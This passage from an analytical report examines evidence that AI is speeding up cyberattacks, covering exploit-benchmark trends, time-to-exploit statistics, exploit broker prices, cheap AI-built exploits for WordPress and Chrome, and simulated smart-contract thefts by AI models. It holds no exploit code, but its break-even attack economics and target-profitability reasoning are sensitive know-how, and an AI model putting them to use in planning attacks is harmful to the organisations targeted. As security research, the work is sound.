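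The third possibility now looks unlikely. In September, GPT-6 Astra completed 59 percent of runs on CyScenarioBench, twice Mythos Preview's rate. Irregular told Epoch AI that scores on this test are comparable between companies. The old trend line would not have reached even Mythos Preview's level until November. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra had.

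The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. Epoch AI calculated its index in June, and the newest models don't all have results on the same tests. Even with an updated index, one model might not be enough to decide between them, because the interval for Mythos Preview was ten months wide and the two explanations differ by only eight months in December. Several models from more than one company would narrow the uncertainty.

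Researchers would also need to run older models on the newer tests. If they ran Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the same token budget and recorded how far each one got, they could compare progress before and after April on one scale. AISI needs longer tasks to measure time horizons. If the best models now have a horizon of 12 hours, adding tasks of up to 96 hours would keep the test useful for about 14 months at the February pace, but only nine months if horizons double every three months.

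Even an isolated break matters to a developer preparing safeguards, because another could follow. Suppose again that the misuse threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the safeguards take a year to build. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the developer would have to start building them when a model's horizon reaches 6.8 hours. To allow for one more jump equal to seven months of progress, it would have to start at 2.4 hours.

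## How fast flaws are attacked after disclosure

The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen a long way since 2018. We would expect this if better models were making attackers faster, but most of the drop came before AI systems were any good at writing exploits.

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reports that the mean time-to-exploit fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, then to 32 days for 2021 and 2022. SecurityBuzz's *Cybercriminals Shave Exploitation Times to Record Lows* gives a mean of 5 days for 2023, based on 138 flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025.

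### What a negative mean signifies

Mandiant's figure is negative when attacks begin, on average, before a patch is available. Zero-days pull the mean down, and n-days pull it up. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". But attackers don't typically start a week early, because the mean is a balance between two very different groups:

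mean time-to-exploit = (share of n-days × average delay after the patch) − (share of zero-days × average head start before it)

Suppose 70 percent of the flaws are zero-days, which attackers first use an average of 19 days before the patch, and attackers first use the other 30 percent an average of 21 days after it. The mean time from patch to first use is then (0.3 × 21) − (0.7 × 19) = −7 days, even though there may be no flaw with a time close to −7 days.

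The mean can also fall without anyone attacking faster. If investigators trace each zero-day attack back ten days further than before, or software makers take ten days longer to fix flaws already under attack, the mean in this example drops from minus 7 to minus 14.

A larger share of zero-days also lowers the mean. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post by matthewnichols (2024) on Google's security forum, reports that attackers first used 97 of the 138 flaws from 2023 as zero-days and 41 as n-days. The zero-day share was thus 70 percent, up from 62 percent in 2021 and 2022. This change explains only part of the drop in the mean from 32 days to 5. If every zero-day counts as zero days, the n-days of 2021 and 2022 must have averaged 84 days, and the 2023 mix alone would have lowered the mean only to about 25 days.

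N-day attacks got faster. CPO Magazine reports that attackers used 12 percent of the 2023 n-days within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. Only two took longer than six months, compared with at least a quarter of exploited flaws in earlier years. The sample is small, however, and the 12 percent represents only five of 41 n-days.

### Flaws that the average leaves out

A flaw that nobody attacks has no time-to-exploit, so the mean covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A hospital can't use the mean to predict how soon attackers will exploit the next flaw in its software, or whether they ever will.

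Some attacked flaws are missing as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks zero-days from its own research and public reports, warns that its numbers may change as investigators discover past incidents. Every zero-day in its 2025 data has a patch, so the data leave out any that attackers were still using unnoticed. The 2023 count of zero-days also excludes products that their makers no longer support, even though such products, like an old hospital scanner that never receives updates, may be the easiest targets.

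Attacks on recently disclosed flaws can look faster than they were because the slowest attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose researchers count 90 flaws disclosed in one year that attackers began using an average of 7 days before their patches. If attackers later begin using ten more of that year's flaws, 200 days after their patches, the average becomes about 14 days after the patch. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 may rise in the same way if it selects flaws by year of disclosure, as it did for 2023.

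### Rapid7's series and the 28.3 percent

The security firm Rapid7 reports a similar fall in a different measure in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). The mean time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 61 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025, and the median fell from 8.5 days to 5. The mean is much higher than the median because a few flaws reach the list very late.

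Rapid7 measures the time until CISA lists the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. VulnCheck (2025) said that flaws appeared on its own list an average of 27 days before they appeared on CISA's. Rapid7's mean could therefore have fallen partly because CISA began listing flaws faster.

*2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) reports on 159 flaws that VulnCheck first learned were under attack in the first quarter of 2025. Attackers exploited 28.3 percent of them, about 45, within a day of disclosure. (CyberScoop gives 48.) The figure is widely repeated as a share of vulnerabilities in general. By May, a VulnCheck press release said that "28% of CVEs are exploited within the first 24 hours of disclosure", which would mean 28 percent of all published flaws.

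The share of flaws attacked by the day of publication is much higher among exploited flaws than among all published flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025) reports that attackers used 32.1 percent of 432 newly exploited flaws, or about 139, on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) says the 432 were equal to 1.9 percent of the flaws published in the first half of 2025, which implies about 22,700 publications. Attackers had therefore used about 0.6 percent of published flaws by the end of the day of publication.

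VulnCheck's share has not risen steadily either. VulnCheck reported 23.6 percent for 2024 and 29.0 percent for 2025, and Garrity reports that the share fell to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

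A median of 80 days and a mean of minus 7 days can both be right. VulnCheck counts from the date a flaw is published, and 55 of the 495 flaws it listed as newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were more than four years old.

Garrity's more detailed counts show that attackers first used 80 of the 884 flaws from 2025 (9 percent) between 1 and 31 days after publication. In the first half of 2026, they used 75 of 495 (15 percent) in that window. The share first used on or before publication day shrank. Both changes would be expected if attackers had become better at learning from disclosures and patches, whether or not AI was the reason.

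### The race between attack and repair

A shorter time-to-exploit matters because fewer systems have the patch when attacks begin. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. The share still exposed t days after the patch is then:

share exposed = (1/2)^(t/30)

The table applies this to Mandiant's means. The last column gives the number of days a system stays open to attack after attacks start, averaged over all systems that had the flaw.

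| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Share exposed when attacks begin | Average days open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | 23% | 10 |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | 36% | 16 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 48% | 21 |
| 2023 | 5 days | 89% | 39 |
| 2024 | −1 day | 100% | 44 |
| 2025 | −7 days | 100% | 50 |

The share exposed rose by 77 percentage points in total, 66 of them by 2023, before AI systems could carry out long attacks. Even in mid-2025, the best models' time horizons on hacking tasks were minutes long.

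The effect of faster attacks depends heavily on the assumption that owners take 30 days to patch half of their systems. If they instead patch half of the remaining systems every week, the share still exposed when attacks begin rises from 4 percent at 32 days to 61 percent at 5 days. If they take 180 days to patch half, it rises only from 88 to 98 percent. Faster attacks therefore remove most of the advantage that careful organisations got from patching quickly, while slow organisations were already exposed almost every time.

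The table also applies the average time to every flaw, which exaggerates the rise in exposure. Every vulnerable system is exposed to a zero-day attack. If 62 percent of the flaws in 2021 and 2022 were zero-days and the rest took 84 days to be attacked, an average of about 67 percent of systems were exposed when attacks began, rather than 48 percent. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 90 percent. Exposure still rose sharply before capable AI agents appeared, but from a higher starting level than the table shows.

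Several older causes could explain the fall. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* suggests that attackers may have been choosing zero-days because these attacks succeed more often, or that defenders had got better at detecting them. TechRadar's *Google warns attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero days* adds that companies were patching faster, which forced attackers to hurry. If so, better defence caused part of the fall.

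Criminals have also sped up other parts of their work by reorganising it. In 2022, a group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a second group. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher, who reports this change, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Mandiant's investigators traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human mistakes and failures in how organisations ran their systems.

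The mean can now show little further change. Once attacks begin before the patch, every vulnerable system is already exposed. Attackers could still find zero-days earlier and use them for longer, which would add to the last column of the table. But AI-assisted attacks on n-days could lower the mean only slightly. In the earlier example, n-days add 6.3 days to the mean, so it would fall only from minus 7 to minus 13.3 even if attackers used every n-day on the day of its patch.

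Time-to-exploit also records only the first attacker. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in SAP's business software that at least four groups probably used before the April 2025 patch and six more used afterwards. For a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, the figures were at least two before and three after. If AI had let 60 more groups use the SAP flaw after the patch, its time-to-exploit would not have changed. AI's effect is therefore more likely to show in how many flaws attackers use, and how many attackers use each one, than in the mean time-to-exploit.

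### Google's study of the first eight months of 2026

The most detailed evidence on the number of flaws is *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group [GTIG], 30 September 2026), which covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GTIG saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

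The monthly average of exploited flaws rose about 70 percent, from 10.5 to 18. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The remaining flaws, the n-days, must have risen from about 2.5 a month to about 7. N-days were about a quarter of the exploited flaws in 2025 but accounted for most of the increase.

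The mean would track such a change badly. Suppose again that zero-days have an average head start of 19 days, and that n-day attacks began 21 days after the patch in 2025 but only 7 days after it in 2026. With GTIG's monthly averages, the mean would go from minus 9.5 days to minus 8.9. That rise would suggest that attackers had slowed down slightly, even though they were using nearly three times as many n-days, three times as quickly.

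Zero-days may have started to increase as well. GTIG counted 22 in August, twice the monthly average for the first eight months of 2026. Without August, the average is between 9 and 10, barely above the 2025 average. A single month is weak evidence, especially because attackers sometimes use several flaws in one attack.

The increase was entirely in flaws that GTIG rates as high-risk. A GTIG analyst quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026) explains that such flaws can be exploited reliably and usually on a wide scale. Attackers used 28 of them in 2025 (2.3 a month) and 75 in the first eight months of 2026 (9.4 a month). The number of other exploited flaws stayed at about 8.3 a month. But if GTIG tends to raise a flaw's rating after an attack, that practice accounts for some of this pattern.

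AI could have contributed to the rise in two ways. GTIG's researchers say it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and disclosures. Defenders may also be using AI to find and disclose more flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Attackers would therefore have had many more serious flaws to choose from, even if their skills had not improved.

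Flaws found by AI tend to be serious. Half of those that GTIG identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer from a distance (*remote code execution*), compared with 26 percent of other flaws. GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers use AI systems to examine critical software. Markovic describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days.

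Mascellino reports that GTIG calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend. Public records undercount flaws found by AI because they have no standard label for them. Garrity reports that Project Glasswing had led to 126 published flaws by mid-2026, and that attackers had used only one of them.

Other lists of exploited flaws show much less acceleration than Google's. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 82 flaws on CISA's list in the first half of 2026 and 239 on Flashpoint's own list.

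| List | Exploited flaws per month, 2025 | Exploited flaws per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GTIG | 10.5 | 18 (January–August) |
| VulnCheck | 74 | 83 (January–June) |
| CISA | 20 | 14 (January–June) |

GTIG's count rose by about 70 percent and VulnCheck's by 12 percent, while CISA's fell by a third. Timing may explain part of the difference, since only GTIG's figures include July and August. The organisations also use different sources and different rules for what counts as evidence of an attack. GTIG's much larger rise could reflect a real increase in the kinds of attacks Google is well placed to see, or an improvement in Google's ability to detect them.

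### Exploits built from patches and rumours

AI reduces the time and skill needed to turn a patch into an attack on unpatched systems, and there is now evidence that attackers use it this way. In November 2026, GTIG and Mandiant described an AI framework that had exploited patched flaws in real attacks without human input. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the framework ran on an attacker's server, monitored popular web applications for security updates, and attacked systems that hadn't installed them. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both criminal groups and government-backed hackers are increasingly using AI across their operations.

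This is stronger evidence than a rise in exploited n-days, because it directly connects AI to the attacks. But one framework can't show how common the practice is or how much of the rise since 2025 it explains.

AI can sometimes find an exploit without seeing the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available.

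Open-source projects often rely on an *embargo*, an agreement to keep a flaw quiet until the fix is ready. Simon Willison comments that such rapid discovery seems incompatible with current embargo practices. A maintainer who asks for help or makes an unusual change to the code may reveal enough for an AI agent to start looking for the flaw. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes remedies including developing fixes in private and releasing updates continuously.

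Attacks prompted by rumours would also confuse the statistics. If attackers hear that a fix is coming and use the flaw two days before the fix is released, the flaw counts as a zero-day under Google's definition. The attackers would seem to have discovered it themselves, though they learned of it from the people repairing it. Some of AI's effect on how attackers use disclosures could therefore appear as a rise in zero-days.

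AI-assisted discovery is increasing the number of patches that attackers can study and defenders must install. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that Microsoft's release that month fixed 622 flaws, two of which attackers had already used. Even if attackers got no faster, they would benefit if the extra work slowed patching. For example, if the time to patch half of all systems rose from 30 days to 45, the share still exposed 30 days after a patch's release would rise from 50 to 63 percent.

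### Data that would isolate AI's effect

Researchers could learn more from the existing records if security firms published n-day delays separately from zero-day head starts. The most useful figure would be the share of newly patched flaws that attackers use within 30 days, with each month's patches tracked for the same length of time. That would remove the bias towards fast attacks in recent data and prevent an attack on a ten-year-old flaw from distorting the result. Firms should also compare the counts with the number of serious flaws disclosed, since that number has grown.

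Comparing different kinds of software would help to distinguish AI from earlier causes. Open-source patches are easier to interpret than patches to closed products, because anyone can read the changes to the source code. If AI is speeding up attacks mainly by reading patches, the delay between disclosure and attack should have fallen more for open-source software, and most steeply after the releases of more capable models in 2026. Better detection or faster patching would probably have affected both kinds of software, and the effects wouldn't follow the dates of model releases. The comparison would be less clear if AI became equally good at interpreting patches to closed products.

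Decoy computers could help hold detection constant. If researchers ran the same set of vulnerable machines every year and recorded attacks in the same way, a rise in recorded attacks couldn't come from better monitoring elsewhere. They could also record how long it takes for the second, fifth and twentieth separate group to attack each flaw, which would reveal an increase in the number of attackers even if the first attack came no sooner.

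Counting published exploits would be less informative. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, and much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's analysis of 2023 found no consistent relationship between the release of a public exploit and the timing of attacks.

The most direct evidence would come from attackers' servers, like the one Google found, and from AI companies' usage records. Investigators could compare when someone asked a model about a patch with when the flaw was first attacked. This would miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, so it would give a minimum estimate of AI use in these attacks.

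Even with good data, detecting a change will take time. Suppose AI has raised the share of exploited n-days that attackers use within a week of the patch from 29 percent, the 2023 figure, to 45 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 140 n-days from before it and 140 from after. At the rate of seven a month on GTIG's list, the second group alone would take 20 months to collect. Researchers could detect the change sooner with a larger list, such as VulnCheck's, if it recorded patch dates.

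## What exploit prices and attack costs show

The three views also differ on whether working exploits are still scarce. For decades, few people could build one, and they rarely bothered with small targets. If AI has ended this scarcity, exploits should be getting cheaper, and attacks on small targets should be starting to make a profit.

### Who buys exploits

Software makers pay *bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting flaws to them so the flaws can be fixed. Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025) reports that Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, and that bonuses can bring the total to more than $4 million. According to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, Google paid about $17 million in bounties in all of 2025. Most rewards are much smaller than Apple's maximum. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the software's makers,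 usually pays between $500 and $150,000.

*Brokers* buy zero-day exploits and sell them, mainly to governments, without telling the maker of the affected product. The buyer can then keep using the flaw, so brokers pay far more than bounty programmes do. For an exploit that takes over a phone, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers 20 to 40 times the prize at the Zero Day Initiative's hacking contests, according to *Edge Under Siege* by TrendAI, the company that runs the initiative.

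Criminals also advertise exploits on forums, where they don't have to prove that the exploits work. In April 2026, a seller asked $17,000 for sole ownership of an exploit that supposedly took over up-to-date iPhones, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The claim was probably false, because Crowdfense was offering at least $5 million for such an exploit.

*Access sellers* break into networks and sell that access to other criminals. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 in its previous report. Most of this rise comes from a change in the sample. Rapid7 added two forums, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. The average on the other, RAMP, was about $6,400. Among the forums in both reports,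 prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums.

### Offers and confirmed sales

The best-known exploit prices are offers, not sale prices. Zerodium, a broker founded in 2015, was the first to publish a full list, although its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the first rule of the business was to "never discuss prices publicly", as Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* reports. The table gives the highest published offers for complete attacks on four targets. The Zerodium figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents helped compile. The Crowdfense figures come from TrendAI.

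| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $7 million |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| WordPress | no figure | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Some offers have been even higher. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense raised its top offer from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, for a phone attack that arrives by text message and needs no action from the victim. SecurityWeek also reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023.

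Confirmed sale prices are rarer than public offers and much lower. Peter Williams stole eight exploits from an American defence contractor and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 each. That is less than 1 percent of the $20 million offer, but the comparison is unfair because the eight may not have included a complete attack on a phone, and a thief has little bargaining power. The FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into a locked iPhone. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists no later sale of a single iPhone exploit with a known price, so there is no public record of what buyers have paid for one since AI models learned to write exploits.

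Published offers are a poor substitute for actual sale prices. The same compilation cites academic research finding that brokers typically pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. But *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a research firm whose prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. Offers can also stay the same for years. Crowdfense's phone prices in early 2026 were the ones it had announced in 2024.

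### How long exploits took to build and how long they lasted

The best data on exploits before AI come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the RAND study that supports Rescorla's argument that different people rarely find the same flaw. It uses information from a private research group on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. It finished almost a third of the exploits within a week, but a tenth took more than 90 days.

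The exploits then lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and perhaps unusual, and that it can't show how often a rival government finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

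Ablon and Bogart concluded that most of an exploit's price comes from its usefulness and scarcity, not from labour. If a researcher costs $1,000 a day, the median 22 days of work, which don't include finding the flaw, cost $22,000. That is 22 percent of the $100,000 that Crowdfense offers for an exploit against a corporate firewall, but less than half a percent of the price of a $5 million phone exploit. If AI did the same work in a day, it would save about a fifth of the price of the firewall exploit and almost none of the price of the phone exploit. The price of the phone exploit would fall only if many more people could find suitable flaws in phones.

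### Two readings of high prices

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of Aisle argues that high prices show that finding flaws is not becoming a commodity. He reports that the top offer for an exploit rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to as much as $9 million today, even though automated tools improved throughout. He reasons that if everyone asks the same few AI models to search the same code, they will find the same flaws, and defenders will soon fix them. A flaw that only one party knows about is then worth more than ever. This argument is also Aisle's sales pitch, since the company sells AI tools for finding flaws and offers customers the ones that public models miss.

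The prices support this argument only weakly. Most of the rise came before 2025, when AI models were still poor at writing exploits for well-defended software. Not every price rose. Crowdfense offered up to $1.5 million for an attack on desktop Chrome in both 2019 and early 2026, which is a decrease after inflation. And because brokers rarely update their lists, an unchanged offer is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

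On the opposing reading, AI has made ordinary exploits cheap, while exploits for hardened phones remain expensive. Vlcek partly agrees, writing that shallow flaws and exploits for flaws already disclosed have "lost most of their value". The disagreement is about how far this change extends to more expensive exploits.

Falling prices would be ambiguous too, because the price of an exploit depends partly on how long it is expected to work. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a new kind of exploit, for a flaw that is still secret but in software that AI models search so heavily that someone else will soon find it. Claudia d'Antoine, who runs an offensive security research company, says such an exploit is as useful as any other zero-day, but only briefly. Suppose a buyer will pay about $60,000 for each month of access to a phone. If exploits went from lasting 6.9 years to lasting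 1.4 years, their price would fall by 80 percent, from about $5 million to about $1 million, even though phones had become no easier to attack.

### What AI has made cheaper

The strongest evidence that the scarcity of exploits is ending is how little they can now cost to make. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, and combine them into an attack that takes over a site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the work took just over ten hours and about $25 of computing. Brokers were offering $500,000 for such an exploit, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). Such exploits had been scarce. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls this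 the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core code in nearly a decade.

The $25 covers only the search that worked. Other people may have run many similar searches and found nothing. But if an exploit sells for $500,000, $25 searches break even when one in 20,000 succeeds. If one in 1,000 succeeded, finding an exploit would cost $25,000 on average.

Browsers are better defended than WordPress, but attacks on them are also getting cheaper. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW combined three flaws into a complete attack on Chrome in six days. Google has since fixed all three. XBOW's staff are specialists, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

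Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the cost of finding one critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. An earlier model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. In July 2026 a newer model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The cost fell tenfold in two months, but the test covered only one flaw, which the testers already knew was there, and Xint sells tools for this work. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of building an exploit.

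Open-weight models can now build working exploits for flaws that already have a patch. Anyday Security (*“No Public PoC” Is Dead*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 the official description and patch for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The model made the program crash or did something more serious for over 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. A crash is one of the less serious results, but 80 percent of the working exploits were for flaws with no published exploit to copy.

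These cases favour the second reading, but with a higher boundary than Vlcek's. Exploits are largely no longer scarce for patched flaws, and they are becoming less scarce for web software and browsers. None of the cases involves an up-to-date phone.

### When an attack pays

Cheaper exploits lead to more attacks only if the attacks become profitable. If p is the chance of success, V the payoff and C the cost of an attempt, an attack pays when:

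p × V > C

The smallest payoff worth pursuing is therefore C / p. At the $2,000 per attempt used earlier and a 4 percent chance of success, this minimum is $50,000. If the cost falls to $200, the minimum falls to $5,000.

How many more targets this brings within reach depends on how their values are distributed. Values such as company revenues often roughly follow a *power law*, in which a few are enormous and most are small. If the exponent is 1, the number of targets worth at least V is:

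N(V) = k / V

where k is a constant. A tenfold fall in cost then makes ten times as many targets profitable, and a fall of 20 percent makes 25 percent more profitable. The growth is proportional and there is no threshold at which it suddenly speeds up. With an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold fall in cost would multiply the number of targets by about 3, and with 1.5 by about 32, but the curve would be smooth in both cases.

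As attack costs fall, the value at risk grows more slowly than the number of profitable targets. Suppose 1,000 targets are worth at least $50,000 each. When the break-even payoff falls to $5,000, another 9,000 become profitable, but together they are worth only about $115 million, the same as the 900 targets worth between $50,000 and $500,000. Each further tenfold fall in cost adds the same amount. Harm could still grow faster than the value at risk, because even a small victim may have to pay thousands of dollars to clean up.

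A jump requires many targets bunched just below today's break-even payoff. The last column of this table adds 4,000 clinics worth $45,000 each to the targets that follow the power law.

| Cost per attempt | Break-even payoff | Profitable targets, power law only | Profitable targets, with the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,600 | $40,000 | 1,250 | 5,250 |
| $800 | $20,000 | 2,500 | 6,500 |
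| $200 | $5,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |

A 20 percent fall in cost now makes more than five times as many targets profitable, and the next 50 percent adds comparatively few.

Shared software can cause such bunching. If criminals can make $20 from each of 4,000 clinics that run the same program, all 4,000 become worth attacking once an exploit for it costs less than $80,000. But as costs keep falling, the next programs worth attacking generally have fewer users, so the steps get smaller.

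The exception is a program that has a huge number of users but has been too hard to attack. A criminal who pays $5 million for a phone exploit and makes $100 per victim needs 50,000 victims to break even before the maker fixes the flaw. If the exploit cost $50,000, 500 victims would be enough. The largest jump in misuse would therefore come from a fall in the cost of attacking phones and browsers, not little-used software.

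Even proportional growth can be sudden under the definition used here. If the whole cost of an attack fell tenfold in two months, as the cost of finding Xint's flaw did, ten times as many targets would become profitable before most organisations could respond. But finding the flaw is only part of the cost, and attackers' costs after a break-in fall more slowly. If a $2,000 attempt includes $350 for finding a flaw, cutting that to $4 lowers the total by only 17 percent.

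### A test on little-used software

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for flaws in 200 Chrome browser add-ons, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, so an attacker would have had to make at least 9 cents per user to cover that cost.

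People still had to check the model's 54 reports. If each took an hour at $50, checking added $2,700 and raised the cost per serious flaw to $990. Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks unprofitable at the time, and noted that companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for a similar kind of flaw. But in this example, a model that could check its own reports would cut the cost per serious flaw by a factor of 11, even if it was no better at finding flaws. A modest improvement in one skill could therefore suddenly make a large group of small programs profitable to attack.

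AI can also raise the payoff from an attack. Ransomware criminals usually make much the same demand of every victim, because studying each one takes too long. Carlini and colleagues expect models to read stolen files and adjust each demand to how much the victim would pay to keep them private. In their test on half a million company emails, a model found about twice as many passwords as ordinary software, but it cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the software. More capable models, which could understand relationships between people, cost several thousand dollars.

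### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

*Smart contracts* are programs that hold and move digital money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can measure the payoff in dollars. In a project supported by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They then let ten AI models attack simulated copies. Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money.

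The models may have read about some of these attacks in training, but they also exploited 19 of the 34 contracts that were attacked after their training data ended. Within a year, the share of these later attacks that AI could carry out rose from 2 to 56 percent (28-fold), while the money taken rose from $5,000 to up to $4.6 million (920-fold). Two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the total, so the revenue curve depends mostly on when a model first exploits those two.

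These figures are revenue, not profit, because the researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw. To estimate profit, they had two models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run, which is just above break-even, at about $1.30 in revenue and $1.22 in cost per contract.

Near that point, a small change in cost has a large effect on profit. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the same computing budget bought about 3.4 times as many successful exploits as it had six months earlier. If another improvement of that size cut the cost of the whole search by the same factor, profit would rise about 12-fold, from $218 to about $2,670. The amount stolen would be the same, but many more people might think the search worthwhile.

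Two flaws are too few to show that such searches are generally profitable. One of them was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, when the researchers ran the test, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to steal. Without that flaw, the search would have lost about $2,300. Competition would also reduce the profit, since only the first thief gets the money. Four days after the model found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

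Smart contracts are unusually favourable targets because attackers don't have to move through a network or negotiate with a victim, so the result doesn't apply directly to hospitals or clinics. But it dates from October 2025, and models have since become much better at writing exploits.

### Prices that would signal a crossing

For ordinary criminals to attack up-to-date phones on a large scale, the real price of a phone exploit would probably have to fall from millions of dollars to tens of thousands. Exploits would also have to last long enough to be useful, so the price per month of use is a better signal than the price alone. In the earlier example, the monthly price stays at about $60,000 while the exploit's price falls from $5 million to $1 million, so the threshold has not been crossed.

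Prices for WordPress exploits should give an earlier signal. If AI can repeatedly find exploits like Kues's, which cost $25 to find, brokers have little reason to keep paying $500,000. If they still pay close to that in 2027, Kues's discovery was probably hard to repeat. Only actual sales would count as evidence, since a broker can leave an old offer on its website at no cost.

Many attackers can already afford exploits for firewalls and other equipment at the edge of company networks. Crowdfense offers $50,000 to $100,000 for exploits against most of this equipment, which TrendAI considers low for the access they provide. If the price fell to $5,000, much smaller criminal groups would be able to afford them. Because many organisations use the same few models of equipment, the lower price could also make many targets profitable to attack at once.

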